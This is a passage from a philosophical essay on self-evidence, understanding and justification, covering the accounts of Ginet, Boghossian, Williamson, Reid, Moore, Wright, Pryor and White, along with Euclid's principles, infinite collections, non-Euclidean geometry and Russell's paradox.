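In *Self-Evidence*, Ginet (2010) returns to something like Reid's view, but for a much smaller class of claims. He holds that fully understanding certain sentences requires believing them. To understand a sentence fully, a person must grasp its grammar and have what he calls application-competence with its descriptive words, which is the ability to tell whether each word applies to a case, given enough information about the case.

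Someone who is unsure whether a rhombus is a flat figure with four equal sides does not fully understand the word "rhombus", because she could measure every side and angle of a figure and still not know whether it was one. But a person can tell triangles from other figures without ever making a mistake and have no idea that a triangle's angles add up to two right angles. She fully understands that claim before she believes it, so it is not self-evident.

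The test can separate claims that look alike. "10 + 10 = 20" means that one ten and one ten make two tens, and anyone who doubts this has not understood it. In binary notation the same sum is "1010 + 1010 = 10100", which means that an eight and a two, plus an eight and a two, make a sixteen and a four. A beginner could fully understand this and still need to check it. Ginet concludes that the two sentences state different facts and only the first is self-evident.

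Ginet's argument that such beliefs are justified does not rely on any faculty of intuition. If fully understanding a sentence involves believing it, we can't criticise a person for believing it, because we can't criticise her for understanding it. This makes the belief blameless but not necessarily true, and Ginet, unlike Audi, does not include truth in his definition of self-evidence.

Ginet illustrates this with the principle that for any property some things have, there is a set of exactly those things. A logician in 1890 might have thought that anyone who doubted this didn't know what a set was. Then Bertrand Russell considered the property of not being a member of oneself. The set of all things with that property would be a member of itself if and only if it were not, which is a contradiction. People who understood the principle now had a reason to reject it. Ginet therefore added the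 proviso that full understanding guarantees belief only in people who have no reason to think the claim incoherent.

### Boghossian on "if" and "tonk"

In *Epistemic Analyticity*, Paul Boghossian (2003) calls a sentence epistemically analytic if grasping its meaning can be enough to justify believing what it states. He does not claim that its meaning alone makes it true. For example, he thinks that facts about squares make "All squares have four sides" true.

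In the easy cases, a person can reason from meanings to truth, as when replacing "bachelor" with its definition yields a truth of logic. But this reasoning uses logic, so something else must entitle us to use logic.

Logicians call the inference "if it is raining, the match is off; it is raining; so the match is off" modus ponens. Anyone who tries to justify modus ponens by argument will probably have to use it. Boghossian answers that being willing to reason this way is part of having the concept *if*. Someone unwilling to do so couldn't have thoughts involving "if" at all, so we can't blame a person who uses the rule for not checking it first.

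The difficulty is that people can invent concepts with bad rules. The logician Arthur Prior made up the word "tonk", with one rule that lets us infer "A tonk B" from A, and another that lets us infer B from "A tonk B". From "grass is green" we get "grass is green tonk pigs can fly", and from that we get "pigs can fly". Michael Dummett used a real word, the old term of abuse "boche". On his account, someone who has this concept is willing to infer that a German person is boche, and that a person who is boche is cruel, but learning the word doesn't entitle anyone to think that Germans are cruel.

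Boghossian therefore restricts the principle to concepts that are not defective. A good concept should, if possible, leave open whether anything falls under it. "Neutrino" does this, since a physicist can use the word to deny that neutrinos exist. "Boche" does not, but we could repair it by saying that *if* there is some property that all Germans have and only cruel people have, then "boche" refers to it. We cannot repair "if" in the same way, because we would need the concept *if* to state the condition. Boghossian thinks we can't be at fault for using *if* as it is, since no more cautious version is available.

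The "boche" example is also a problem for Ginet's claim that we can't criticise people for understanding something. If understanding the word required believing that Germans were cruel, we could criticise people for understanding it. Ginet might reply that a historian understands the word without inferring that Germans are cruel. That seems right, but then Dummett was wrong about what having the concept requires. Schechter and Enoch, in *Meaning and Justification*, doubt the whole approach and argue that facts about meaning cannot be the fundamental explanation of why we are justified in using modus ponens.

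### Peter and Stephen

Timothy Williamson, in *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007), argued that understanding a sentence never guarantees accepting it. He described two native speakers of English who reject even "every vixen is a vixen", which seems undeniable.

Peter thinks that "every F is a G" implies that there is at least one F. He also believes a conspiracy theory on which there are no foxes, and so no vixens. He concludes that "every vixen is a vixen" is false. Stephen has a theory of vague words on which "this is a vixen" is neither true nor false for a borderline case, such as some remote ancestor of modern foxes. On his theory, "if this is a vixen, then it is a vixen" is also neither true nor false in such a case, so "every vixen is a vixen" is not true. Both men use "every" and "vixen" as everyone else does in daily life, so even if their theories are bad, the problem is not that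 they don't know what the words mean.

Their case does not directly threaten Audi, who never said that understanding forces anyone to believe. He can say that both men have a justification but that their theories keep them from using it.

Ginet answers Peter's case by changing the sentence to "if there are vixens, then every vixen is a vixen", which Peter can accept. For Stephen, he adds a second proviso, excluding people who have reason to think that the sentence is neither true nor false. He thinks no more provisos are needed. If an ordinary speaker with no theories about logic hesitated over the amended sentence, he says, that would show conclusively that the speaker had not understood it. This is hard to deny, but Ginet added both provisos in response to particular counterexamples, and another clever theory might require a third. He could avoid this by excluding anyone with any reason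 at all for doubt, but then his claim would be close to trivial.

Boghossian (2020), in *Intuition, Understanding, and the A Priori*, replies that a person can find a claim compelling when considering it on its own and still reject it because of a theory, just as someone in handcuffs may keep the disposition to hit out. He argues that only the compulsion felt when considering the claim on its own belongs to understanding. So Stephen could find "every vixen is a vixen" as compelling as anyone does and still reject it.

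Williamson then asked us to imagine an expert who no longer feels even the pull of an inference. Boghossian (2020) calls her Vanna in *Reply to Williamson on Intuition, Understanding, and the A Priori*. She first rejects the inference from "Mary ate the apple and the pear" to "Mary ate the apple" because of some difficulty in quantum mechanics, and years later the inference no longer tempts her. Williamson thinks she still understands "and", since she remembers the temptation, knows that other people will feel it, and can explain to them why she thinks they are wrong. Boghossian thinks she may now have a different concept. If a child learning the word saw no reason to think that Mary had eaten the apple, we would say that he had not learned "and" yet, and Boghossian sees no reason to hold Vanna to a more lenient standard because she used to be a logician.

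Williamson responds in *Boghossian on Intuition, Understanding, and the A Priori Once Again* (2020) that people lose such dispositions whenever they learn mathematics. Beginners are tempted by a certain kind of mistake, and with enough practice the temptation goes away. This shows that a person can stop finding something compelling without losing the concepts involved, but not that she could do so with *every* inference. The inference about Mary is a plausible exception. The child's case is a fair test of what it takes to learn "and", but Vanna learned it long ago, and Boghossian and Williamson disagree about whether what she has left is enough for understanding it.

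It is also unclear how much depends on this. *Williamson on Conceptual Truth* (2006), a blog post about an earlier version of Williamson's argument, objected that no current philosopher held the view he was attacking, that anyone who understands a conceptual truth knows it, though Ginet defended something fairly close to it four years later. *Is Understanding Epistemic in Nature?* notes that Williamson's target is a link with no exceptions. If understanding normally leads to assent but a theory can prevent it, we should expect exceptions like Peter and Stephen.

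### "Because I understand it"

Suppose someone asks Ross why he believes there is a duty to keep promises, and he replies, "Because I understand it." Stratton-Lake, who used to accept Audi's account, came to find this answer very odd. We would expect a reason for thinking the claim true, and his understanding it doesn't seem to be one, since people understand false claims just as well.

Stratton-Lake explains the oddity by arguing that, unless a claim is analytic, whatever justifies believing it must be evidence for it, meaning something that makes it more likely to be true. Understanding a claim is not evidence for it, apart from a few special cases such as "I understand this sentence". Moral principles are not analytic, so understanding them cannot justify believing them. It only lets us consider them clearly, and something else must justify the belief. He thinks this is an intuition, a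 state in which the claim seems true.

He still thinks understanding matters. He imagines having a brain implant that makes some poorly understood proposition seem true to him without improving his understanding of it. He would be no more justified in believing it than before. So a seeming justifies a belief only if it comes, at least partly, from understanding. He offers a revised definition, on which a self-evident proposition is a truth that a *clear intuition* would justify us in believing and enable us to know. But he recommends that intuitionists stop talking about self-evidence, since intuitions would now provide all the justification.

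Audi's defenders have two replies. First, "because I understand it" sounds just as odd as a reason for believing that all bachelors are unmarried, yet Stratton-Lake allows that understanding may justify that belief. The oddity is therefore weak evidence that understanding can't justify a belief. Second, Stratton-Lake makes this exception because he thinks analytic claims are true in virtue of their meaning, which we grasp when we understand them, but Boghossian denies that any claim is true in that way. If Boghossian is right, understanding can justify a belief about squares even though squares rather than meanings make it true, and Stratton-Lake needs another reason to deny that understanding can justify moral beliefs.

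Boghossian has such a reason. He points out that the definition of a quadrilateral mentions four sides joined end to end but not angles, yet anyone who grasps it can work out that a quadrilateral has four interior angles. Suppose that someone's concept of wrongness includes the idea that it is wrong to ignore another person's pain when one could easily help. He can infer that ignoring such pain is wrong, but we can still ask whether his concept is the correct one, the one that picks out what really deserves moral disapproval. The same question would make no sense for his concept of a quadrilateral. Boghossian, who had long hoped to explain a priori justification without intuitions, concluded that justifying substantive moral principles requires them. This seems a better argument than the one from oddity, because it explains why understanding is enough in geometry but not in ethics.

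### Whether "adequate" means "agrees with me"

Audi could still reply that an *adequate* understanding of a moral principle includes more than knowing the definitions of its words. But if Ross tells Sidgwick that he must not understand a principle adequately because he does not accept it, Ross has only restated their disagreement. The charge has force only if we can tell whether someone's understanding is adequate without first asking whether he agrees.

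Most of the abilities on Audi's list pass this test. An atheist can explain the doctrine of the Trinity, say what follows from it and tell it apart from heresies, sometimes better than believers can. An egoist can do the same with Sidgwick's principle. The ability to meet objections is less neutral. Ross will think he answers the objection about harmless promise-breaking by saying that some duty remains even there. Sidgwick may think this reply misses the objection, and it is hard to decide between them without taking a view on whether Ross's principle is true.

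If we define adequate understanding in a way that favours neither side, both men understand the principle adequately, and we need to explain why the same understanding supports Ross's belief and not Sidgwick's doubt. Boghossian offers the comparison of someone who sees a fox in New York but is convinced that there are no foxes there, only dogs that look like them. He has good visual evidence that it is a fox, but his theory stops him from using it. This shows that a person can have a justification and overlook it. But in this case we can say that he has overlooked the way the animal looks, and we can describe that without assuming that it is a fox. Nobody has described what Sidgwick overlooked in a way that he would have had to accept.

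Ginet's test works better for "rhombus" than for "duty". If someone denies that a rhombus has four equal sides, we can have her sort some figures and show with a ruler that she has sorted them wrongly. We have no such independent check for "duty". A person who denies that there is a duty to keep promises will not apply the word to keeping promises, and we can count this as a mistake only if we already think that the duty exists. Ross can fairly accuse an opponent of misunderstanding if she takes him to mean that no promise may ever be broken, because he can point to the words she has misread. If she still disagrees after correcting that, he needs to appeal to something other than her understanding.

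## Belief in perception and an external world

Most people looking at a hand are more certain that it is there than they are of Ross's duties or Sidgwick's principle, and would be puzzled if asked to argue for it. They are just as certain that things exist outside their minds, though some careful philosophers have denied this.

Before he tried to prove that things exist outside our minds, Moore worked out what "outside our minds" means. A headache, or the after-image someone sees with her eyes shut, cannot exist at a time when nobody is having any experience. A soap bubble could, even if it happens to burst while someone is still looking at it. Moore counted anything that could exist at such a time as external to our minds. Someone who denies that there is an external world is saying that everything is like the headache in this respect. This is not a contradiction, because our experiences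 could be exactly as they are even if nothing else existed.

Thomas Reid traces the debate over whether the external world's existence needs proof in *Judgment* (modernised text, 2006), the sixth of his *Essays on the Intellectual Powers of Man* (1785). Until Descartes, he says, philosophers took the existence of the sun, moon, earth and sea for granted. Descartes thought it needed a proof, and Malebranche, Arnauld and Locke agreed and tried to supply one. Reid found all their proofs weak, as did Bishop Berkeley, who concluded that there was no matter, only minds and their ideas. Reid thought Descartes's mistake was to ask for a proof, so he did not look for a better one.

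### Reid's contingent first principles

A contingent truth is one that might have been otherwise, such as that the earth goes round the sun. Reid listed twelve contingent truths that he thought were first principles, which need no argument. One is that the things we clearly perceive by our senses exist and are what we perceive them to be. Others are that the thoughts and feelings we are conscious of exist, that the events we clearly remember happened, and that the natural faculties by which we tell truth from error do not deceive us.

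To show how odd it is to demand proof of such principles, Reid imagined a defence lawyer who grants that the witnesses are honest and clearly remember the crime, but objects that nobody has ever proved that clear memories match the past. The jury would think the lawyer had lost his mind, and Reid held that an argument too absurd for a court is also too absurd for philosophy. This conclusion is somewhat hasty, because a philosopher can question the reliability of memory, which a court has to take for granted in order to decide whether the prisoner is guilty.

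Reid had a better argument against sceptics who distrust some faculties and not others. Hume raised doubts about matter, causes and even his own mind, but never about whether he had the thoughts and sensations he was conscious of. Yet nobody has proved that consciousness is trustworthy, and it is hard to see how anyone could without relying on it. If the lack of a proof is a reason to distrust the senses, it is also a reason to distrust consciousness. In an earlier book, Reid made the same point about sceptics who trust reason but not perception, saying of the two faculties that "they came both out of the same shop" (quoted in Alston 1985, *Thomas Reid on Epistemic Principles*). As Alston presents the argument, a sceptic who distrusts every faculty has no grounds for saying anything, and one who trusts some faculties without proof has no good reason to demand a proof for the others.

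A sceptic could reply that he does have a reason to distrust the senses but not consciousness. It is easy to describe someone who seems to see a hand when there isn't one, since this happens in dreams, but much harder to describe someone who feels a pain and has no pain. So Reid's argument works against a sceptic who complains only that nobody has *proved* the senses reliable, but not against one who complains that the senses can go wrong in a way that consciousness can't. The second sceptic still has trouble justifying his trust in reason, because people often make mistakes in arguments and his case against the senses is itself an argument.

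### Five ways to confirm a first principle

Reid accepted that honest people can disagree about first principles. He thought no one could prove these principles directly, but he described five ways of reasoning that help to tell real ones from false ones.

| Way of reasoning | An example from Reid | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Parity with a principle the opponent accepts | Hume trusts consciousness but not the senses | Inconsistency in the opponent, who could also cure it by trusting neither |
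| Absurd consequences | Without matter, Berkeley has no evidence that he has family or friends | Truth, if both sides know that the consequence is false |
| General consent | People everywhere live as if there were a material world | Truth, if so many people are unlikely to share one mistake |
| Early appearance | A one-year-old treats her nurse as a thinking being | The belief's origin, which is neither teaching nor bad reasoning |
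| Practical necessity | Anyone without the belief would behave absurdly | Our inability to live without the belief |

Tracing a claim's absurd consequences is proof by contradiction, which mathematicians use constantly. General agreement also has some weight. Reid pointed out that a mathematician who has checked a new proof is rightly more confident after a competent friend has checked it too. He thought that everyone is a competent judge on questions of common sense, so agreement counts for a great deal unless someone can point to a cause of error as widespread as the belief.

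The fact that a belief appears early in life and is necessary in practice shows mainly that we cannot help having it. Reid himself gave a reason not to infer that such beliefs are true when he remarked that young children attribute thought to lifeless objects and have to learn better. So a belief can arise early, without teaching or reasoning, and still be false.

Alston found a further difficulty, which also affects the appeal to general consent. We learn by watching and listening that other people trust their senses, and that people who ignore their eyes get hurt. If we use these facts to show that the senses are reliable, we rely on a source of belief to show that the same source can be trusted. Alston called this epistemic circularity. Reid had seen the problem, and compared it to trying to find out whether a man is honest by asking him.

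Alston therefore claimed less for Reid's marks. By trusting our senses, we could have discovered reasons to distrust them. Scientists might have found, for instance, that people's perceptual beliefs have no regular connection with the objects around them, but they have found nothing of the kind. Some unreliable senses would also pass this test, but others would fail it, so passing gives us some reason to trust ours. Alston did not claim to have shown that our senses are reliable, but he concluded that we have no rationally better alternative to trusting them, except where we find particular reasons not to.

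### Moore's two hands

Moore thought it was easy to prove that external things exist. As he held up his hands at the British Academy in 1939, he said "here is one hand" and "here is another". He concluded that two human hands existed, and therefore that at least two external things did.

Moore said that his argument was a proof only if it met three conditions: the premise had to differ from the conclusion, he had to know the premise and not merely believe it, and the conclusion had to follow from it. He thought his lecture-hall demonstration plainly met all three, and compared it with settling a disagreement about whether a page contains three misprints by pointing to each one. Someone who suspected that one of his hands was artificial could check by coming up and pressing it. But he did not believe that there could be a general proof of all premises like "here is a hand".

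Moore asked whether there were any further conditions a rigorous proof had to meet, and answered, "Perhaps there may be; I do not know". Many readers have thought this naive. Someone who doubts that there are external things will also doubt that Moore is holding up a real hand, so she seems to need his conclusion before she can accept his premise.

Doulas (2026), in *Moore's Fourth Condition*, reports archival evidence that Moore had thought hard about this. In lectures in 1928–29, Moore had accepted a condition of independence, that we must be able to know a proof's premises without already knowing its conclusion. He applied it to his own argument against the claim that nothing has shape or size, in which he pointed to his desk. He said the argument was not circular, because he could know that the desk had shape without first knowing that some things do. By contrast, "God inspired the Bible,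 and the Bible says that God exists, so God exists" is circular, because nobody could know that God inspired a book without first knowing that there was a God.

In notes for lectures in 1938–39, Moore came across an example he could not deal with: the logician J. N. Keynes wrote a preface dated 1884, so he was alive in 1884. The argument is perfectly good, but nobody could know that Keynes wrote the preface then without knowing that he was alive. It therefore seemed to Moore to fail the condition of independence, just as the argument about the Bible does. He wrote, "This question is what I can't answer", and said he had nothing clear to add about begging the question. He left the condition out of his British Academy lecture a few months later.

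The difficulty may come from an ambiguity. Someone who knows that Keynes wrote the preface in 1884 will also know that he was alive then, but she need not have known it first. She can learn both by opening the book and seeing the date. Moore's lectures ten years earlier had asked about prior knowledge, which is the right question. Doulas mentions a more charitable reading of Moore, on which a dated preface is good evidence that its author was alive only if we already have some reason to think he hadn't died before that date.

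Doulas suggests, while admitting that this is speculative, that Moore was switching between two ideas of proof. Some proofs display grounds that a person already accepts. If she knows that the bill was $114.50 and that she tipped 20 per cent, a short calculation shows that she paid $137.40. Other proofs are supposed to persuade someone who doubts the conclusion, as pointing out the misprints does. Moore's proof works well enough as a display, but it is much less clear that it could persuade anyone. In a shorter account of his findings, Doulas adds that Moore was arguing against idealists, who say there are no material things, and not against sceptics, who say nobody knows whether there are. Doulas thinks even an idealist can grant that Moore knows he has two hands.

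### Wright's objection and Pryor's defence

Wright (2002), in *Antisceptics Simple and Subtle*, agrees with Moore that we can't always demand a proof of the premises, but he thinks Moore's proof of an external world fails because of how its premise is supported.

His objection depends on the distinction between closure and transmission of justification. Closure is the principle that if someone is justified in believing one thing and knows that it entails another, she is also justified in believing the other. An argument *transmits* justification if someone can become justified in believing its conclusion, perhaps for the first time, by seeing that it follows from premises she is justified in believing. Closure can hold where transmission fails. Moretti's *The dogmatist, Moore's proof and transmission failure* discusses Wright's example of identical twins, Jessica and Jocelyn. Someone sees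 a girl who looks like Jessica and reasons, "This is Jessica, so it isn't Jocelyn." The girl's looks support the premise only if the observer already has some other reason to rule out Jocelyn, such as knowing that Jocelyn is abroad. The observer may be justified in believing both the premise and the conclusion, but the argument gives her no new reason to believe the conclusion.

In *The Perils of Dogmatism*, Wright argues that Moore's proof has the same fault. Suppose someone had reason to think she was a brain in a vat, with no hands, and that a scientist's computer controlled all her experiences. An experience of holding up a hand would then be evidence that the computer had reached the hand illusion in its program. So the experience supports "here is a hand" only for someone who already has a warrant for accepting that there is a material world.

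This threatens to make scepticism unavoidable, since it is hard to see how anyone could get a warrant for believing in a material world except by perceiving things in it. Wright's solution is that we have an *entitlement* to accept that the material world exists, a rational warrant that does not depend on evidence. We don't have to do anything to earn it, and he compares such entitlements to benefits from a welfare state. A sceptic may feel that Wright has conceded the main point, that we have no evidence for the material world. Wright could answer that rational acceptance doesn't always require evidence, but he then has to explain how an entitlement differs from a convenient assumption.

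James Pryor holds that we can learn things by looking without first having a warrant for accepting a material world. On his view, which he calls dogmatism, someone who has an experience as if there is a hand in front of her thereby has immediate prima facie justification for believing that there is. It is immediate because it doesn't rest on justification for believing anything else, including that her eyes are reliable. She can lose it if she gets reason to think that she is dreaming or that the hand is plastic, but she doesn't need to rule these out first. Pryor therefore sees nothing wrong with how the premise of Moore's proof supports its conclusion. The proof is useless against someone who doubts the conclusion, but only because her doubt prevents her from accepting the premise.

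Moretti accepts dogmatism for the sake of argument and finds a different fault in Moore's proof. Suppose someone is looking at a hand when a trustworthy friend tells her it is a plastic replica. She loses her justification for believing that it is a hand, but not for believing that there is something material in front of her, so the second justification can't have depended on the first. If so, Moore's experience directly supported the existence of material things, and he didn't need the premise about his hands. This seems right, so a philosopher can agree with Pryor about perception and still find fault with the proof.

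### The convincing fake hand

Roger White raised a problem for dogmatism using the probability theory described in an earlier section. Suppose Ann is about to look at the end of a stranger's arm. She thinks she will probably see a real hand, but knows there might be a stump, or an artificial hand so good that nobody could tell by looking. A real hand and a convincing fake would both certainly look like a hand, and a stump would not. When she looks, she seems to see a hand. She can therefore rule out the stump, and has to divide her old credences in the other two possibilities by their total, 0.92, so that they add up to 1.

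| Claim | Before looking | After seeming to see a hand |
|---|---|---|
| It is a real hand | 0.90 | 0.978 |
| It is a convincing fake | 0.02 | 0.022 |
| It is a stump | 0.08 | 0 |
| It is *not* a convincing fake | 0.98 | 0.978 |

Ann is now more confident that she is looking at a hand, and slightly less confident that she is not looking at a fake. The direction of these changes doesn't depend on the numbers, because a convincing fake would make it look as if there were a hand, so the appearance of a hand can't count against there being a fake. Her final credence in a real hand can't be higher than her original credence that there was no fake. If she had begun by giving 0.50 to a hand and 0.42 to a fake, she would have ended at only 0.54 for the hand.

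This is awkward for Pryor. On his view, Ann can be justified in believing that there is a hand without first being justified in believing that there is no fake. Since a hand isn't a fake, she could then infer that there is no fake. But looking has made her less confident that there is no fake, so it is hard to see how it could justify her in believing this. White (2006) concluded in *Problems for Dogmatism* that an experience justifies a belief only if the person has independent justification for rejecting the sceptical alternatives.

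Ordinary illusions follow the same pattern, but people can usually check for them. *A Puzzle for Dogmatism* describes a table that is equally likely to be red or white, in light that has a one in three chance of being red. If a white table looks red only in red light, then seeing a red-looking table raises the probability of a red table from 0.5 to 0.75. It also raises the probability of a white table in red light, from about 0.17 to 0.25. The observer can then look at the lamp to see which is true. A brain in a vat can't check independently in this way, because the scientist controls every check it could make.

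Dogmatists could reply that White has shown what Ann must be justified in believing, but not what her belief in the hand is *based on*. Wright notes that deduction has the same structure. Suppose someone reasons that it is raining, that the match is off if it rains, and therefore that the match is off. She can't consistently doubt that her inference is valid, but "this inference is valid" is not one of her premises. If it had to be, she would need a further premise about the new inference, and so on, and she would never reach the conclusion. In the same way, Ann may need to be justified in believing that there is no fake, although her belief in the hand is based only on what she sees. Dogmatists who reply this way can still hold that perception justifies beliefs immediately, but they must give up Pryor's claim that Ann needs nothing more than an absence of reasons for doubt, and accept that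 she can't learn that there is no fake by reasoning as Moore did.

Jehle and Weatherson (2012), in *Dogmatism, Probability and Logical Uncertainty*, offer a more radical reply. White's calculation assumes classical logic, in which Ann's credences in "it is a fake" and "it is not a fake" must add up to 1, so if one rises the other must fall. Intuitionistic logic, named after a school of mathematics, does not count every claim of the form "p or not-p" as a truth of logic. Martin Smith (2017), in *Intuitionistic Probability and the Bayesian Objection to Dogmatism*, explains that White's result does not hold in the corresponding theory of probability. Ann could begin with little confidence in either claim, and the same experience could raise her confidence in both. This reply has a serious drawback, because the hand at the end of the stranger's arm surely is either a fake or not, and it would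 be surprising if we had to doubt this to explain how people know hands when they see them.

### Hinges

Ludwig Wittgenstein thought that both Moore and the sceptics had misunderstood the kind of certainty we have about our hands. In the notes that became *On Certainty*, written in the last two years of his life, he compared some beliefs to the hinges of a door, which have to stay still if the door is to turn. In Doulas's summary, hinges support our practices of giving reasons but are exempt from proof and doubt. Wittgenstein remarked that if a blind man asked him whether he had two hands, he would not look to make sure. If he doubted that he had hands, he said, he didn't see why he should trust his eyes.

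This explains well why Moore's proof seems odd. A proof should start from something more certain than its conclusion, and in ordinary circumstances nothing is more certain to us than that we have hands. It also explains why a sceptic's doubts seem idle, since testing anything means leaving some other things untested. But a belief can be a hinge and still be false. Wittgenstein himself gave the example that everybody around him was sure nobody could get to the moon, and astronauts landed there eighteen years after he died. This doesn't refute him, since he allowed that hinges can shift over time.

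### Jill's intuition

Julia Smith, in *Intuitionist Anti-Skepticism, Evidence, and Disagreement* (2025), describes two students, Jack and Jill, who have just seen *The Matrix*, a film in which computers feed people a simulated world. Jack starts to wonder seriously whether anything around him is real. Jill can't think of a test that would satisfy him, but she remains sure that they are not in a simulation. Most people would say that Jill is being reasonable and Jack isn't. Michael Bergmann defends confidence like Jill's in *Radical Skepticism and Epistemic Intuition* (2021).

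According to Bergmann, Jill's evidence includes *epistemic intuitions*, which are seemings about whether beliefs are justified, reliable and so on. It seems to her that it would be irrational to take the simulation seriously. A sceptical principle may also seem plausible to her, such as that she knows something only if she can rule out every alternative. But if the first intuition is much stronger and survives reflection, she is justified in following it and rejecting the principle. Reid and Moore both started from everyday beliefs, and Bergmann adds an account of what justifies doing so.

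Bergmann thinks that seemings are evidence because our beliefs are based on them. Suppose that a demon instantly replaces the basketball in front of you with a perfect hallucination of one. You will go on believing that there is a ball there until the hallucination ends. Bergmann concludes that your belief was based on your experience and not on the ball. He also finds it plausible that someone deceived by a demon all her life, with experiences just like yours, would be as justified in her beliefs as you are. If he is right, Jill's evidence is the same as it would be if Jack's fears were true. Her belief can still be reasonable, but her evidence does not guarantee that it is correct.

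Smith objects that Bergmann does not use "evidence" in its usual sense. A detective may go to bed 80 per cent sure that Mr X is the murderer, think over the same reports the next morning, and become 80 per cent sure that it was Ms Y. We would say that he now understood his evidence better. On Bergmann's view, the detective's evidence has changed, because different things now seem true to him.

Smith's objection about disagreement is more serious. Bergmann allows people to discount an opponent's intuitions if they have strong evidence that their own are reliable and only weak evidence that the opponent's are. When two people remember a birthday differently, we can check whose memory has been right in the past. We usually can't do this for philosophical, moral and religious intuitions, so each side is left with the impression that its own are the reliable ones. Smith worries that each will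 then be justified in dismissing the other, and that neither will have much reason to keep talking. Jill is in a better position, because Jack also relies on his senses to find his way out of the cinema. But this is Reid's parity argument, and it helps Jill only because she can appeal to Jack's behaviour as well as her own intuition.

### Whether such beliefs are self-evident

Reid called his first principles self-evident in the older sense, meaning that anyone who understands them believes them. Alston points out that this would not have troubled Hume, who agreed that nature makes us believe in external objects but wanted to know whether those beliefs were true.

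The word "self-evident" fits perceptual beliefs even less well on Audi's definition. "There is a tree in front of me" is evident to someone who sees the tree but not to someone who merely understands the claim, just as "here is a hand" is not evident to someone who hears it over the telephone. Alston calls such claims *immediately evident* because the perceiver doesn't infer them from anything else. He treats self-evident claims as a special case in which understanding is all a person needs. Reid sometimes saw the difference. In a passage Alston quotes, he says that the existence of things we perceive "cannot, with propriety, be called an axiom", though his reason was that axioms are necessary truths.

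The general principle that our senses are reliable isn't self-evident either. Seeing a tree makes it evident that there is a tree, but not that perception is usually right. If people could know the principle just by understanding it, they could establish the reliability of the senses by reason alone, without circularity, which Reid thought was impossible.

The remaining claim is that there are things outside our minds. We can understand this claim and know what such things would be like, as Moore's soap bubble illustrates, without knowing whether any exist. If Moretti's dogmatist is right, anyone who seems to see a hand has immediate justification for believing that they do. If Wright is right, she was entitled to accept the claim before she looked. She doesn't need to prove the claim on either view, and her justification doesn't come from understanding it.

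## Abstract principles once called self-evident

Around 300 BC Euclid began his *Elements* with statements that he expected readers to accept without proof. One was that equals added to equals make equals, which Sidgwick later used as his model of self-evidence. Another was that the whole is greater than the part, and a third was that two lines which lean towards each other will eventually meet. These last two seemed about as secure as the first for most of the next two thousand years, but neither has kept that standing. In the nineteenth century logicians relied on another principle, about sets, which turned out to be contradictory.

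### The whole and the part

A pie is bigger than a slice of it, and Euclid's principle seems just as obvious for collections. The even numbers are only part of the whole numbers, because 1, 3, 5 and so on are left out. So there should be more whole numbers than even numbers. But we can pair each whole number with its double:

| Whole number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | ... | n | ... |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
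| Its double | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | ... | 2n | ... |

A host who sees one guest in every chair and nobody standing knows, without counting, that there are as many guests as chairs. By the same standard, there are as many even numbers as whole numbers, because each whole number can be paired with its double, leaving no number of either kind without a partner.

"Greater" covers two notions of size. One collection can be greater than another because it contains everything in the other and something more, or because some of its members are left over however we try to pair the two off. The two notions always agree for finite collections, so people who thought only about those had no reason to separate them. Galileo noticed in 1638 that they disagree for infinite collections, and concluded that "greater", "equal" and "less" don't apply to the infinite at all. In the 1870s and 1880s Georg Cantor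 and Richard Dedekind instead took pairing as the measure of size. Infinite collections can still differ in size by this measure, since Cantor proved that no pairing can match the whole numbers with all the points on a line.

The concept of size therefore split in two. On the first notion, a collection is larger than another if it contains everything in the other and more, so Euclid's principle that the whole is greater than the part is trivially true of collections. On the second, collections are equal in size if their members can be paired off, and the principle is false of infinite collections. Mathematicians have also worked out ways of counting on which there are fewer even numbers than whole numbers, but these require giving up the rule that collections which pair off are equal. People who found Euclid's principle self-evident had grasped a truth, but had not noticed that the principle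 could mean two things.

Euclid's assumption that equals taken from equals leave equals also fails if equality means one-to-one pairing. Taking the even numbers from the whole numbers leaves the odd numbers, while taking away all the whole numbers leaves nothing, although we removed equally many each time. Sidgwick's example, about adding equals, still holds.

### Parallel lines

According to Euclid's parallel postulate, if a straight line crosses two others and the interior angles on one side add up to less than two right angles, the two lines will meet on that side when extended far enough. Given Euclid's other assumptions, this is equivalent to the claim that exactly one parallel to a line passes through any point not on it.

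The postulate is more complicated than Euclid's others, and it concerns what happens at distances too great to observe. Mathematicians spent centuries trying to prove it from the rest. In 1733 the Jesuit Girolamo Saccheri assumed it was false and looked for a contradiction. He derived many strange results and rejected them as repugnant to the nature of a straight line, but none was a contradiction. About a century later János Bolyai and Nikolai Lobachevsky accepted such results as theorems of a different geometry, in which a line has many parallels through the same point.

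A contradiction might still have turned up later. Eugenio Beltrami dealt with this worry in 1868 by using Euclid's geometry to build models of the new one. One of them works like this:

1. Draw an ordinary circle, and let "point" mean a point inside it.
2. Let "line" mean a chord of the circle, without its endpoints.
3. Measure distance so that the edge is infinitely far away. If the circle has a radius of 1, a point at a distance r from the centre by ruler is at a distance ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)) by the new measure. Ruler distances of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 become about 1.5, 2.6 and 3.8, so we can extend a line as far as we like without reaching the edge.
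4. Choose a chord and a point not on it. Many chords pass through that point without meeting the first chord inside the circle, and all of them count as parallel to it.

With a matching measure of angles, Euclid's other postulates all hold in the model. For example, exactly one chord passes through any two points inside the circle. If someone derived a contradiction from the new geometry, we could replace "line" with "chord" at every step, use the new measures of distance and angle, and get a contradiction in Euclid's geometry. So if Euclid's geometry is consistent, the geometry that denies his parallel postulate is consistent too.

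Euclid didn't mean a chord by "line" or measure distance in this way, but that doesn't affect the result, because a formal contradiction depends on the form of sentences and not on what their descriptive words stand for. The model shows that mathematicians can adopt the postulate or drop it. It does not show whether physical space obeys the postulate. Kant thought that geometry was a priori knowledge of space, but according to general relativity, space near massive bodies departs slightly from Euclid's geometry.

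### Every condition determines a set

A set is a collection considered as a single thing. In trying to derive arithmetic from logic, Frege needed a principle to the effect that for any condition there is a set of exactly the things that meet it. Ginet had to add a proviso to his account of self-evidence because of this principle.

Most sets are not members of themselves. The set of teacups, for example, is not a teacup. But the set of everything that *isn't* a teacup would be a member of itself, because it isn't a teacup either. Russell's contradiction follows in six lines:

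1. For every condition, there is a set whose members are exactly the things that meet it.
2. So there is a set, R, whose members are exactly the things that are not members of themselves.
3. R is a thing too, so R is a member of R if and only if R is not a member of R.
4. Suppose R is a member of R. Then, by line 3, it is not. So the supposition is false, and R is not a member of R.
5. But then, by line 3 again, R is a member of R.
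6. So R is a member of R and R is not a member of R.

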